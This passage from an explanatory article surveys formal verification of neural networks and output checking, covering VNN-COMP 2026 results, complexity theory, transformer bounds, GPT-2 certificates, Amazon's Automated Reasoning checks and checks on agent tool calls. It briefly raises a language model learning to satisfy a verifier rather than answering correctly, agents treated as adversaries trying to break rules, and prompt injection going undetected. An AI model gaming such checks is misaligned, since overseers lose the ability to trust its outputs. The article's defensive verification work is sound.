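The aerospace company Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark that avoids the problem of images. Its three networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, such as a bearing or a pump, from sensor readings over a period of time. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they are worn instead of at fixed intervals. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, and Collins proposed three types of property:

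- Robustness: the estimate stays within bounds when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger signs of wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- If-then: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate lies in an expected range.

The robustness and monotonicity properties apply only around individual points from a test dataset. The if-then properties are closer to ordinary engineering requirements because they cover whole operating ranges.

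Seven tools decided all 62 cases in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. Current verifiers can therefore handle networks of a size an aerospace company considers realistic. The 17 violations show that training on real engineering data does not guarantee such basic properties. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as a use case for future avionics and do not report whether Collins corrected the networks.

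Collins also worked with EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, on *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a report published in April 2023. Ladner and colleagues cite the report for the view that checking a trained model's correctness and robustness is a crucial step in showing that the model has no unintended functions.

DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets developers use formal analysis for some verification objectives. Learned models fit DO-178C badly because it expects developers to trace code back to requirements, and they can't do this for individual weights. EASA's 2024 guidance for machine learning therefore adds "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished model. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation,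 ED-324/ARP6983.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but perform inadequately, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to AI components. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full international standard.

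## Where verification of learned models becomes too expensive

With n unstable ReLU neurons, a verifier may have to examine up to 2ⁿ cases. Tight bounds and learned clauses often let it skip almost all of them, but complexity theory suggests that no method can do so for every network.

### Worst-case results

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, given a list of which neurons are active in a violation, a computer only has to solve a linear problem, which it can do quickly. To show that the problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, they translated 3-SAT into questions about networks. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which every clause joins three variables or their negations with "or".

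Ladner and colleagues describe a VNN-COMP benchmark built on the same idea. Take the formula

(p or q or r) and (not p or not q or r)

and let p, q and r be network inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true.

1. Add one neuron for each clause: g₁ = ReLU(1 − p − q − r) and g₂ = ReLU(p + q − r − 1). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, a neuron outputs 1 when its clause is false and 0 when it is true.
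2. Define the first output as y₁ = 1 − g₁ − g₂. It reaches 1 only if both clauses are true.
3. Rule out fractions. With every input at 0.5, both neurons output 0, and the same would happen for any 3-SAT formula. The second output, y₂, therefore adds up ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) over all three variables x. This term is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.
4. Ask the verifier for an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. One exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

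A 3-SAT formula with v variables and c clauses can be encoded in a single layer of only c + 2v ReLU neurons, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would also be a fast solver for all 3-SAT formulas. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) conclude in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a complete verifier must take exponential time in the worst case. This conclusion assumes that P ≠ NP. An incomplete verifier can run in polynomial time but will leave some questions undecided.

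The theorem assumes exact arithmetic over the reals. For quantized networks, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that checking the exact bits is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers believe some of them are much harder than anything in NP. As with the million-bit vectors in SMT-LIB, the result depends on writing bit widths as ordinary numbers. If every number in the network has 8 bits, the problem is in NP, because running the network on a proposed counterexample is enough to check it.

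Smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh contain exponentials, which Tarski's decision method for polynomials does not cover. Macintyre and Wilkie showed in 1996 that a decision method for the reals with exponentials exists if Schanuel's conjecture, a statement in number theory, is true. Vorobyov and Ilyushin write that the exact complexity of verifying smooth networks is an active research question. They add that the hardness result they cite for such networks concerns training, not verification.

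Transformers, the networks behind current language models, can contain ReLU layers, and are then at least as hard to verify as ReLU networks. They also accept inputs of varying length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied encoders, which read a whole text and can classify it. If texts can have any length and numbers any precision, no program can decide for every encoder whether some text leads to a given answer. With fixed-width numbers the problem becomes decidable, but some versions are still NExpTime-hard. A deployed model has a maximum input length and finite precision, so a computer could in principle try every input.

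### Why many networks are easier

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each kind. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, or about 10³⁰ possible assignments. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and a fourth tool, Bright, decided all 100. An ordinary SAT solver would handle formulas of this size almost instantly, so the result is not impressive in itself, but it shows that NP-completeness predicts little about how hard a particular problem is.

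Finding a violation is often much easier than ruling one out. Three other tools, NNV, n2v and ACT, found a solution for each of the 50 satisfiable formulas. Of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas, ACT proved one unsatisfiable and the other two tools proved none.

The 2ⁿ total also includes combinations of neuron states that never occur. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches between on and off at a straight line in the plane. If that layer has 300 neurons, the 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, and only one combination of states occurs in each. The number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 300 inputs or more, all 2³⁰⁰ combinations can occur.

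### What the best verifier could decide in 2026

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's regular track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Almost a third of the problems, 1,080, concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. Without these, its share falls from 94% to 91%. Of the 209 problems it left undecided, 206 came from image-recognition benchmarks.

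The percentages say little about how often a typical check succeeds, because the designers selected the problems. For several image benchmarks, they removed cases that simple bound propagation could prove. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed some of the benchmarks, including the vision transformers. The table shows how varied the problems were:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted inputs | Decided by α,β-CROWN |
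|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to between one and all of the pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | each input from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | a box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small changes to an image | 177 of 200 |
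| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | small changes to an image | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200 |

The largest network in the table has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN decided every problem for it. Size still affects memory use and the computation needed for each bound, but other properties matter more.

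### Unstable neurons and input regions

A tool called Relusplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify without changing what it computes. It does this by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. For example, a ReLU neuron whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z. A user could replace it with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

which also equals z, but now two neurons can each be on or off. The competition used 120 problems based on this tool, some with the original network and some with an altered one. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all of them. SuperSimple, which never splits cases, decided 52.

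The permitted inputs largely determine how many neurons are unstable. If only one pixel of an image can change, most neurons in the early layers of VGG16 have no connection to it, so their values stay fixed. α,β-CROWN proved 15 of the 18 VGG16 properties in under 30 seconds each, but the other three took 17 to 18 minutes.

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of the neurons. Cutting each range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for a two-input lattice network and 100,000 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, it would give 10³⁰⁷². The low number of inputs helps explain why five tools decided every lattice problem, even for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

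A large input space is less of an obstacle when the requirement is false. In the extended track, a model with 1.2 million inputs had counterexamples for all six of its properties, and four tools found all of them.

### Products inside a transformer

In an ordinary network, every multiplication involves a fixed weight. A transformer's attention layers, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the others, also multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) singles out these products as a challenge that does not arise in classic network verification. For a text of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 768 numbers each, the first such step in one layer involves 100 × 100 × 768 products, or about 7.7 million.

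Suppose x and y both lie between −1 and 1. Two planes bound their product from above:

xy ≤ 1 + x − y
xy ≤ 1 − x + y

At x = 1 and y = −1, the product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1 there, but the first gives 3. At x = −1 and y = 1, the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. Taking the smaller value at every point would give a much tighter bound, but that bound would not be linear, and the number of combinations of planes grows exponentially with the number of products. Liu and colleagues' baseline method always uses the first plane.

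They instead write the smaller value with a ReLU:

(1 + x − y) − ReLU(2x − 2y)

A verifier can then treat this ReLU like any other and replace it with the line α(2x − 2y), for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives the first plane, α = 1 gives the second, and α = 0.5 gives the flat bound xy ≤ 1. An optimizer can search for the value of α that gives the best result for the whole network.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,400 checks of ten models that classify the sentiment of a text, including TinyBERT, a small language model. The bounds improved in most cases, but the checks took longer. Huang, Wei and colleagues also interpolate between such planes in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (2026), and report that the advantage grows with network depth. Both methods tighten the bounds on each product, but errors still accumulate through the layers. Attention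 also contains a softmax, which divides exponentials by their sum and needs its own bounds.

The vision transformers in the competition were deliberately simple, with two or three layers and three attention heads (units that each compute one pattern of attention). They classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The designers also replaced layer normalization, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with a version that is easier to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems undecided within the 100-second limit. ACT reported a proof for all 200 in about a second each. That result needs caution because the designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof.

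Nonlinear operations do not always put a network out of reach, since α,β-CROWN left only one of the power-grid problems undecided.

### The cost of certified training

The power-grid study used certified training, which trains a network with a penalty on its computed bounds. This method has made verification time a bottleneck. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still unfinished after 1,000 seconds each, and these alone used about 35 days of computing time.

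| Images and permitted change | Network | Classified correctly | Also proved robust | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
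| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The unfinished checks leave it unclear which of the first two networks is more robust. Depending on how those checks would turn out, the standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of the images, and the wide one on between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Fewer checks timed out at the larger change of 8/255 than at 2/255, although the verifier had to cover many more inputs. Training for a larger change probably produces a simpler network with fewer unstable neurons. It also lowers accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

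For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these properties, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 and Vibecheck 33. No other tool decided more than 20.

### More graphics processors

Verification can also fail because the bounds don't fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large models to spread α,β-CROWN's bound propagation over two graphics processors (GPUs).

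The first technique, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU half of the weights and half of the coefficients in the bounds. For a network with 262,144 hidden neurons, this cut memory use per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But within the divided parts, the verifier has to use simple ranges for some neurons, which loosens the bounds. In a network with six layers of 256 neurons, the bounds moved by more than 700, far too much to prove anything useful.

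With the second technique, fully sharded data parallelism, each GPU stores half of the weights and fetches the other half whenever a layer needs it. The bounds were identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory fell by 34% to 39% on networks with wide layers. The verifier also completed a proof for one of the large CIFAR-100 networks. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes α take up most of the memory, and this technique does not split them between the GPUs.

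More GPUs can bound more cases at once, but the number of cases may grow exponentially with the number of neurons split. In the worst case, doubling the number of GPUs only compensates for splitting one more neuron.

### Certificates for GPT-2

OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, fewer than VGG16. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed certificates that an attention head in GPT-2 small keeps giving the most weight to the same token when every number representing the input text changes by up to a radius ε.

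Earlier research had found that heads 1 and 10 in the first layer respond to a repeated name in a sentence. On 60 test sentences with ε = 0.0005, head 10 received a certificate for all 60 and head 1 for only one. This difference is useful for explaining the model, because researchers looking at single inputs had put both heads in the same category.

Zhang and colleagues also checked groups of heads, which researchers call circuits when they perform a task together. Heads 1 and 10 passed as a pair on one of the 60 sentences, while heads 3 and 4 passed on all 60, even at twice the radius.

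Zhang and colleagues calculate that a certified radius ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The certificates therefore don't cover replacing even one word with its closest neighbour.

Not all of these certificates are strict proofs. The bounds used to determine which token gets the most weight in the first layer follow from the mathematics alone. For deeper layers and for the whole model, Zhang and colleagues estimate the approximation error from samples and multiply it by a safety factor, which is 2 for end-to-end results on GPT-2. They call the results sound, and their attacks found no counterexample in 450 trials. But samples can miss the largest error, so these certificates are strong evidence rather than proofs. A fully proven error bound is available as a fallback, but it is looser.

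Verification time rises quickly with model size. Each sample took about 45 minutes for GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters. The method certified 41.1% of cases, although attacks failed to find a violation in 90.9%. NeuralSAT's developers have also started work on large GPT models with a method called ZonoGPT, which Ladner and colleagues list among the tool's publications.

### Language models as black boxes

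Many companies keep their models' weights secret, so an outsider can only submit texts and read the answers. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a sound verifier would then need, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs. The model might violate the safety requirement on any text the verifier skipped. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens.

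The lower bound does not apply to a verifier that can use the weights, or to a model known to have a simple structure. Agarwal and colleagues try to provide this structure by approximating a transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a numerical weight on each transition. Existing algorithms can compare and analyse these automata.

The method is far from able to verify a deployed language model. The construction covers a decoder with a single attention layer, whereas GPT-2 small has twelve. It also uses a table with a row for every text up to a chosen length. With GPT-2's vocabulary and a length of only two tokens, the table would already have about 2.5 billion rows. A separate statistical test then checks whether the automaton and the model produce similar texts, with a small probability of error.

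### The next token and the harm

Even a complete proof about a language model's next token would establish little about its whole answer. For example, a verifier might prove that when a hospital's language model is writing about a dose, its next token will be "5" for every small change to the prompt. The proof would not show whether the following token will be "milligrams" or "grams", or whether 5 milligrams is safe for the patient. To check the whole answer, the verifier would have to cover hundreds of tokens, each of which depends on all the earlier ones.

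Verifying a claim about harm also requires a formal specification. Inequalities over tokens cannot express the requirement that no answer may help someone make a poison, because the same sentence might help a poisoner or a doctor treating a victim.

Researchers can instead verify small classifiers, such as the two sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP. One handles medical questions to a chatbot, and the other handles users asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The benchmark's designers generated variants of a sentence and drew the smallest box containing the resulting points. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives the same answer for every point in the box.

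α,β-CROWN proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no real sentence would produce, while a new paraphrase could fall outside the box. The proof does not cover Sentence-BERT either, and a correctly classified question can still receive a harmful answer.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of advanced AI on proofs despite the computation this requires. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Clark Barrett, who worked on both SMT-LIB and Reluplex, co-wrote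 the paper.

The vancomycin controller is a small example of this design. Its world model is the drug equation, its specification is the concentration limit, and Marabou and Rocq together act as the verifier.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that formal verification won't give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Proofs are about symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which a prover could derive what will happen. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very difficult to get. The vancomycin case supports this objection, because an error in a single constant could take a patient over the limit even though the case needs only one equation for one drug.

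Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, answered Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Ammann argues that the approach does not depend on proving theorems about the weights of a large network, and that a world model can be useful without describing everything. Engineers already use imperfect models of bridges and add a safety margin.

This reply largely answers the objection that large networks take too much computation to verify, since a verifier could examine a proposed action instead of the network that produced it. It is less convincing for dangers that nobody knows how to model. Grid operators have equations for power flow and can measure how far the real grid departs from them, but there is no comparable equation for what a reader will do with a paragraph of text.

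## Checking each output when the model itself cannot be verified

The hospital pump could withhold a dose without any proof about the model that proposed it, because the solver only had to compare one number with three rules. This also works for a language model with billions of parameters, because the constraints don't include its weights. Each time the model gives an answer or proposes an action, a program translates that output into constraints, and a solver checks them against written rules.

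The check has to run on every output. A pass means that the output complies with the rules as someone formalized them, but the rules may be wrong and the facts in the output may be false. If a 60-year-old claims to be 70 to get a senior discount, the solver uses 70 as the age.

An SMT solver can directly check a numerical output, such as a dose in millilitres an hour, but an answer in English must first be translated into logical formulas. Another language model usually does the translation, so the process still includes an unverified model.

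### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, sells a service of this kind called Automated Reasoning checks. A company such as an airline uploads its refund policy, and the service checks a chatbot's answers against it. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how the service builds the rules:

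1. It splits the document into passages.
2. A language model turns each passage into SMT-LIB variables and rules, with an English description of every variable. If the SMT-LIB contains an error, the model gets the error message and tries again.
3. The service combines the passages. It merges variables whose descriptions are close in meaning, and renames variables that share a name but mean different things.
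4. People can then vet the result.

The third step can itself introduce errors. In the dialysis requirements, using one variable for both the set conductivity and the measured conductivity made a necessary rule look redundant. Vetting is also a lot of work for a long document. The service produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules from a 274-page document.

To help reviewers, the service runs some of the audits described earlier, such as a search for contradictory rules. It also shows each rule in English built from fixed templates, so no language model can distort the wording. The solver can generate test cases from the rules and work out what the rules imply in each one, so an expert who disagrees with a result knows that the rules are at fault.

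To check an answer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises P and a conclusion C. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", P is that the visitor has at least $50 and C is that entry is allowed. The solver counts how many translations imply "if P then C". It ignores any translation that contradicts P, because such a translation would imply the statement for any C. By default, all three must agree. VERIMED compared five translations by one model in a similar way. Using different models makes a shared mistake less likely but doesn't rule it out.

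With M for the policy's rules, the main verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning | What the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | no check against the policy |
| Impossible | M implies not P | "M and P" is unsat |
| Invalid | M and P imply not C | "M and P and C" is unsat |
| Valid | M and P imply C | "M and P and not C" is unsat |
| Satisfiable | M and P imply neither | both of the last two queries are sat |

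The service tests for Impossible before the three verdicts below it, because premises that contradict the rules would otherwise make every answer both Valid and Invalid. It also returns NoTranslations for text that matches none of the policy's variables and TooComplex for text that is too long to process.

A Valid verdict applies only to the parts of an answer that the variables capture. AWS's documentation, *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, gives the example of a student who wants to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the claim might pass. The checks only report findings, so the company's own software has to withhold a bad answer. They also don't detect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the text it reads.

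### The price of a park ticket

An and colleagues illustrate the checks with a park's admission policy. A ticket costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Visitors over 65 get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee for the discount, and a 10% tax applies at the end. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and a chatbot answers no.

The obvious calculation supports the chatbot's answer. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax brings it to $35.75, so the visitor is 35 cents short.

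But the park also sells credits in blocks of five for $3, and each credit is worth $1 towards the ticket. Credits can cover at most half of the admission, and anyone who uses them gets only 25% off. The ticket then costs $28.125 plus the $10 fee, or $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9 and reduce the $38.125 to $23.125. With tax, the total, including the credits, is about $35.34, which is 6 cents less than the visitor has.

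A short script reproduces the check for this visitor. The variable `blocks` is an integer, and `to_real` converts it for use with real numbers.

```
(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const blocks Int)                   ; blocks of 5 credits
(define-fun n () Real (to_real blocks))
(define-fun fee () Real                      ; dollars, before tax
  (ite (= blocks 0) 32.5 38.125))
(define-fun total () Real                    ; dollars, with tax
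  (* 1.1 (+ (- fee (* 5.0 n)) (* 3.0 n))))
(assert (>= blocks 0))
(assert (<= (* 10.0 n) fee))                 ; credits cover at most half

(push 1)
(assert (<= total 35.4))                     ; can "no" be wrong?
(check-sat)                                  ; sat: blocks = 3
(pop 1)

(push 1)
(assert (not (<= total 35.4)))               ; can "no" be right?
(check-sat)                                  ; sat, for instance blocks = 0
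(pop 1)
```

Both queries return "sat", so the verdict is Satisfiable. An and colleagues gave the same question to two 2025 models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and both accepted the chatbot's "no". The models assumed that the smaller discount would make credits more expensive, without calculating the price.

Most people would call this answer wrong, since the visitor can get in by buying 15 credits. The result is only Satisfiable because the solver treats the number of credits as an unknown fact, although the visitor can choose it. The solver's feedback includes one case where the answer is true and one where it is false, which is enough for the chatbot to change its answer to "yes, if you buy 15 credits", which would be Valid.

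The verdict also depends on whether the admission, half of which credits can cover, includes the $10 processing fee. An and colleagues include it, which allows up to 19 credits. Without the fee, half of the $28.125 admission is about $14, so the visitor could use only ten credits and would need at least $35.75 however many they bought. The chatbot's "no" would then be Valid. Comparing three translations of the answer can't reveal this problem because the ambiguity is in the policy, so someone at the park has to decide what the rule means.

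### How often an approval is wrong

An and colleagues tested the service on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 563 question-answer pairs about written policies. Of these, 377 are valid and 186 are not. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition. They ran every pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had vetted.

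When the service required three translations to agree, it accepted 169 of the 1,131 valid answers, a recall of 14.9%. It also accepted 10 wrong answers. An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4%, meaning the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals. Researchers who build verifiers use the word differently. An and colleagues acknowledge that a service that rejected everything would score 100% on their measure, and they report recall alongside it. For a customer who has received an approved answer, the more useful figure is the share of approved answers that were wrong, which is 10 out of 179, or 5.6%.

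The table compares the service with other methods. A language-model judge reads the policy and the answer, then gives a verdict without using a solver. SelfCheckGPT checks several responses from a model for inconsistencies, and LINC translates text into logic for a theorem prover.

| Method | Valid answers accepted (of 1,131) | Wrong answers accepted (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong | "Soundness" |
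|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, three of three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% | 99.4% |
| Amazon, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 6.8% | 99.2% |
| Amazon, a single translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% | 98.4% |
| Three judges, unanimous | 366 | 30 | 7.6% | 98.2% |
| One judge with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% | 97.1% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 10.8% | 93.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 1.3% | 99.9% |

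Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also almost half of the correct ones. The single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with time to reason, accepted 3.7 times as many valid answers as the strictest version of Amazon's service, and 7.3% of its approvals were wrong, compared with 5.6% for the service. Ten errors are too few to show that the service's error rate is lower, especially since the count includes each question three times. LINC made the fewest mistakes but failed to process 696 of the 1,689 cases.

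These shares also depend on how many of the answers are wrong to begin with, which was a third in the test. If a chatbot were wrong only one time in ten and the other rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of the approvals by Amazon's service would be wrong, compared with 1.7% of the judge's.

The service is easier to justify where a wrong approval does far more harm than a delay, because it let through 10 of the 558 wrong answers and the judge let through 49. An and colleagues argue that a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff. But at this recall, the service would also send about 17 of every 20 correct answers for revision or staff review, and each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average. The service also returns the rules and values behind most verdicts, so an auditor can check the reasoning.

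### Better rules and revised answers

Vetting helped in a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy with 62 test questions. With unvetted rules, the service accepted 11 of the 44 valid answers and 2 of the 18 wrong ones. After people spent several hours revising the rules, it accepted 20 valid answers and no wrong ones. Only about a third of the questions were new to the people revising the rules, and 18 wrong answers are too few to show that the error rate is close to zero.

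One test asked about a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then left. The answer correctly said that the passenger could get a refund, but the verdict was Impossible because one rule ruled out refunds for anyone who missed a flight that operated, while another granted them to anyone denied boarding. The first rule came from a general statement early in the document, and the translation left out the exceptions that came later.

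The Ryanair document also offers a possible refund for delays of at least five hours, but it doesn't make clear whether passengers who fly anyway can claim it, and only the airline can settle that.

The service's feedback can also improve the answers. On policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a language model revise each rejected answer, and the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. That rise alone could mean that the model learned to satisfy the check. Better evidence comes from 14 questions in ConditionalQA-logic that the source documents do not answer. After up to ten rounds, Amazon's service approved an answer to one of them, while a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine and a single judge approved answers to all 14.

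AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (June 2026) announced two ways to automate part of the vetting. The first changes the rules until they pass the customer's own tests. The second rewrites variable descriptions and type definitions so that translations differ less often. Both save work, but they could also settle a question like the one about delays without anyone at the airline noticing. AWS also provides a report that links each rule to the statements it came from, which makes such changes easier to review.

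### Infrastructure code

A program written by a language model is another output that someone can check before using it. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built a checker called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for configuring servers. It does not use an SMT solver, but it compares each program with a formal statement of what the user wants:

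1. The user approves a request in a formal language close to English, such as "install zsh".
2. Astrogator looks up details that the user may not know, such as package names, in a database that the researchers compiled by hand.
3. It runs both the request and the program symbolically, leaving unknown facts about the server open, and records how each would change the server.
4. It accepts the program if it makes every change in the request under compatible starting conditions. The program may also make other changes, which Astrogator can list for the user.

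The researchers chose 21 tasks and had six language models each write ten programs per task, 1,260 in all. Tests on virtual machines showed that 334 of the programs worked. Astrogator accepted 277 of the working programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 faulty ones (92%). About one in five of the programs it accepted (70 of 347) were faulty.

One task accounts for 49 of those 70. The task was to copy a file to a new location, but the description didn't name the machine that held the original. The researchers meant the server, but the models copied the file from the computer that runs Ansible. Astrogator accepted these programs because they would work if that computer held a file with the same contents. It listed this assumption in its output, but nobody reviewed such lists in the experiment. Excluding this task, 7% of the accepted programs were faulty.

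Seven other errors occurred because Astrogator allows programs to make changes beyond those requested. For example, one task was to restart a server if necessary, and some programs restarted it every time. Astrogator allowed this because the request did not exclude unnecessary restarts. Adding "otherwise do not restart" to the request would rule them out.

Most of the wrong rejections happened because the database held only one answer to each question. For example, Astrogator rejected programs that used `/usr/bin/zsh` because the database listed only `/bin/zsh`, although both paths work.

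Councilman and colleagues wrote the formal requests themselves, so the 83% does not include errors in translating a user's English. The share of working programs was low partly because the models were GPT-4 and five small open ones. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but a user who knows nothing about Ansible would still need a way to find those that remain.

### Tool calls by agents

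Language-model agents act by calling tools, which are functions for tasks such as cancelling a booking or sending a payment. A tool call is easier to check than an English answer because a program can copy its name and arguments directly into constraints.

*Soteria* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's whole plan before any of it runs. The plan must never get stuck, must follow every policy, and must meet each tool's precondition, a condition that has to hold before the agent uses the tool. For the last of these, the system has to show that

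what the plan knows at this point, and its condition for making the call, imply the precondition

What the plan knows comes from the results that earlier tools guarantee. This is the kind of claim that an SMT solver can prove by refutation. Suppose an airline's cancellation tool accepts only bookings made less than 24 hours ago, while the agent plans to use it for bookings up to 24 hours old:

```
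(set-logic QF_LRA)
(declare-const age Real)                     ; hours since booking
(assert (>= age 0.0))                        ; guaranteed by an earlier tool
(assert (<= age 24.0))                       ; the plan's condition
(assert (not (< age 24.0)))                  ; the precondition fails
(check-sat)                                  ; sat: age = 24.0
```

The check rejects the plan before anyone loses a booking, but it relies on the description of each tool. If the booking database returns the wrong time, a plan that passed can still cancel the wrong ticket.

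*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, a 2026 proposal, also leaves the plan open and has Z3 search over every sequence of requests that a model could send, as if the model were trying to break the rules. "Unsat" then means that no model, however capable, can break them, but only in sessions up to a chosen length. Ten copies of the vancomycin network would have had the same limitation, and an inductive invariant would again be the way to remove it.

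Solvers can also help test agents. *MANTRA* (2026) uses Z3 to build tests of whether agents follow a company's procedures, such as checking the inventory before assigning a warehouse worker. One set of formulas describes what each tool requires and changes, and another describes what counts as compliance. Z3 searches for a short sequence of tool calls where the two sets conflict, which would mean the test itself contains a mistake.

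Some checks on tool calls need no solver. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates that block forbidden calls, and checks the gates in milliseconds by comparing names in the rules with names in the tools' definitions. In policies for an airline and a shop, it found nine conditions that depended on an argument the tool did not have, each of which would have permanently blocked its tool. A solver is useful for checking whether two numerical limits conflict, which comparing names cannot show.

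### Proofs about the surrounding software

The program that withholds a dose or blocks a tool call is ordinary software, and a bug in it can let through an output that the check correctly rejected. Proofs about such software used to take experts years, but language models can now write many of them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

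*Pre-QED* (2026) explains the method. Many libraries come with fuzz tests, small programs that call the library with random inputs to see whether it crashes. The project compiled each library and its test for RISC-V, a type of processor, and automatically generated the claim that the test never crashes. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, the proof assistant used for the vancomycin theorem, and Rocq checked it. The project covered 239 tests and found hundreds of bugs, including some that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzz test would be unlikely to find.

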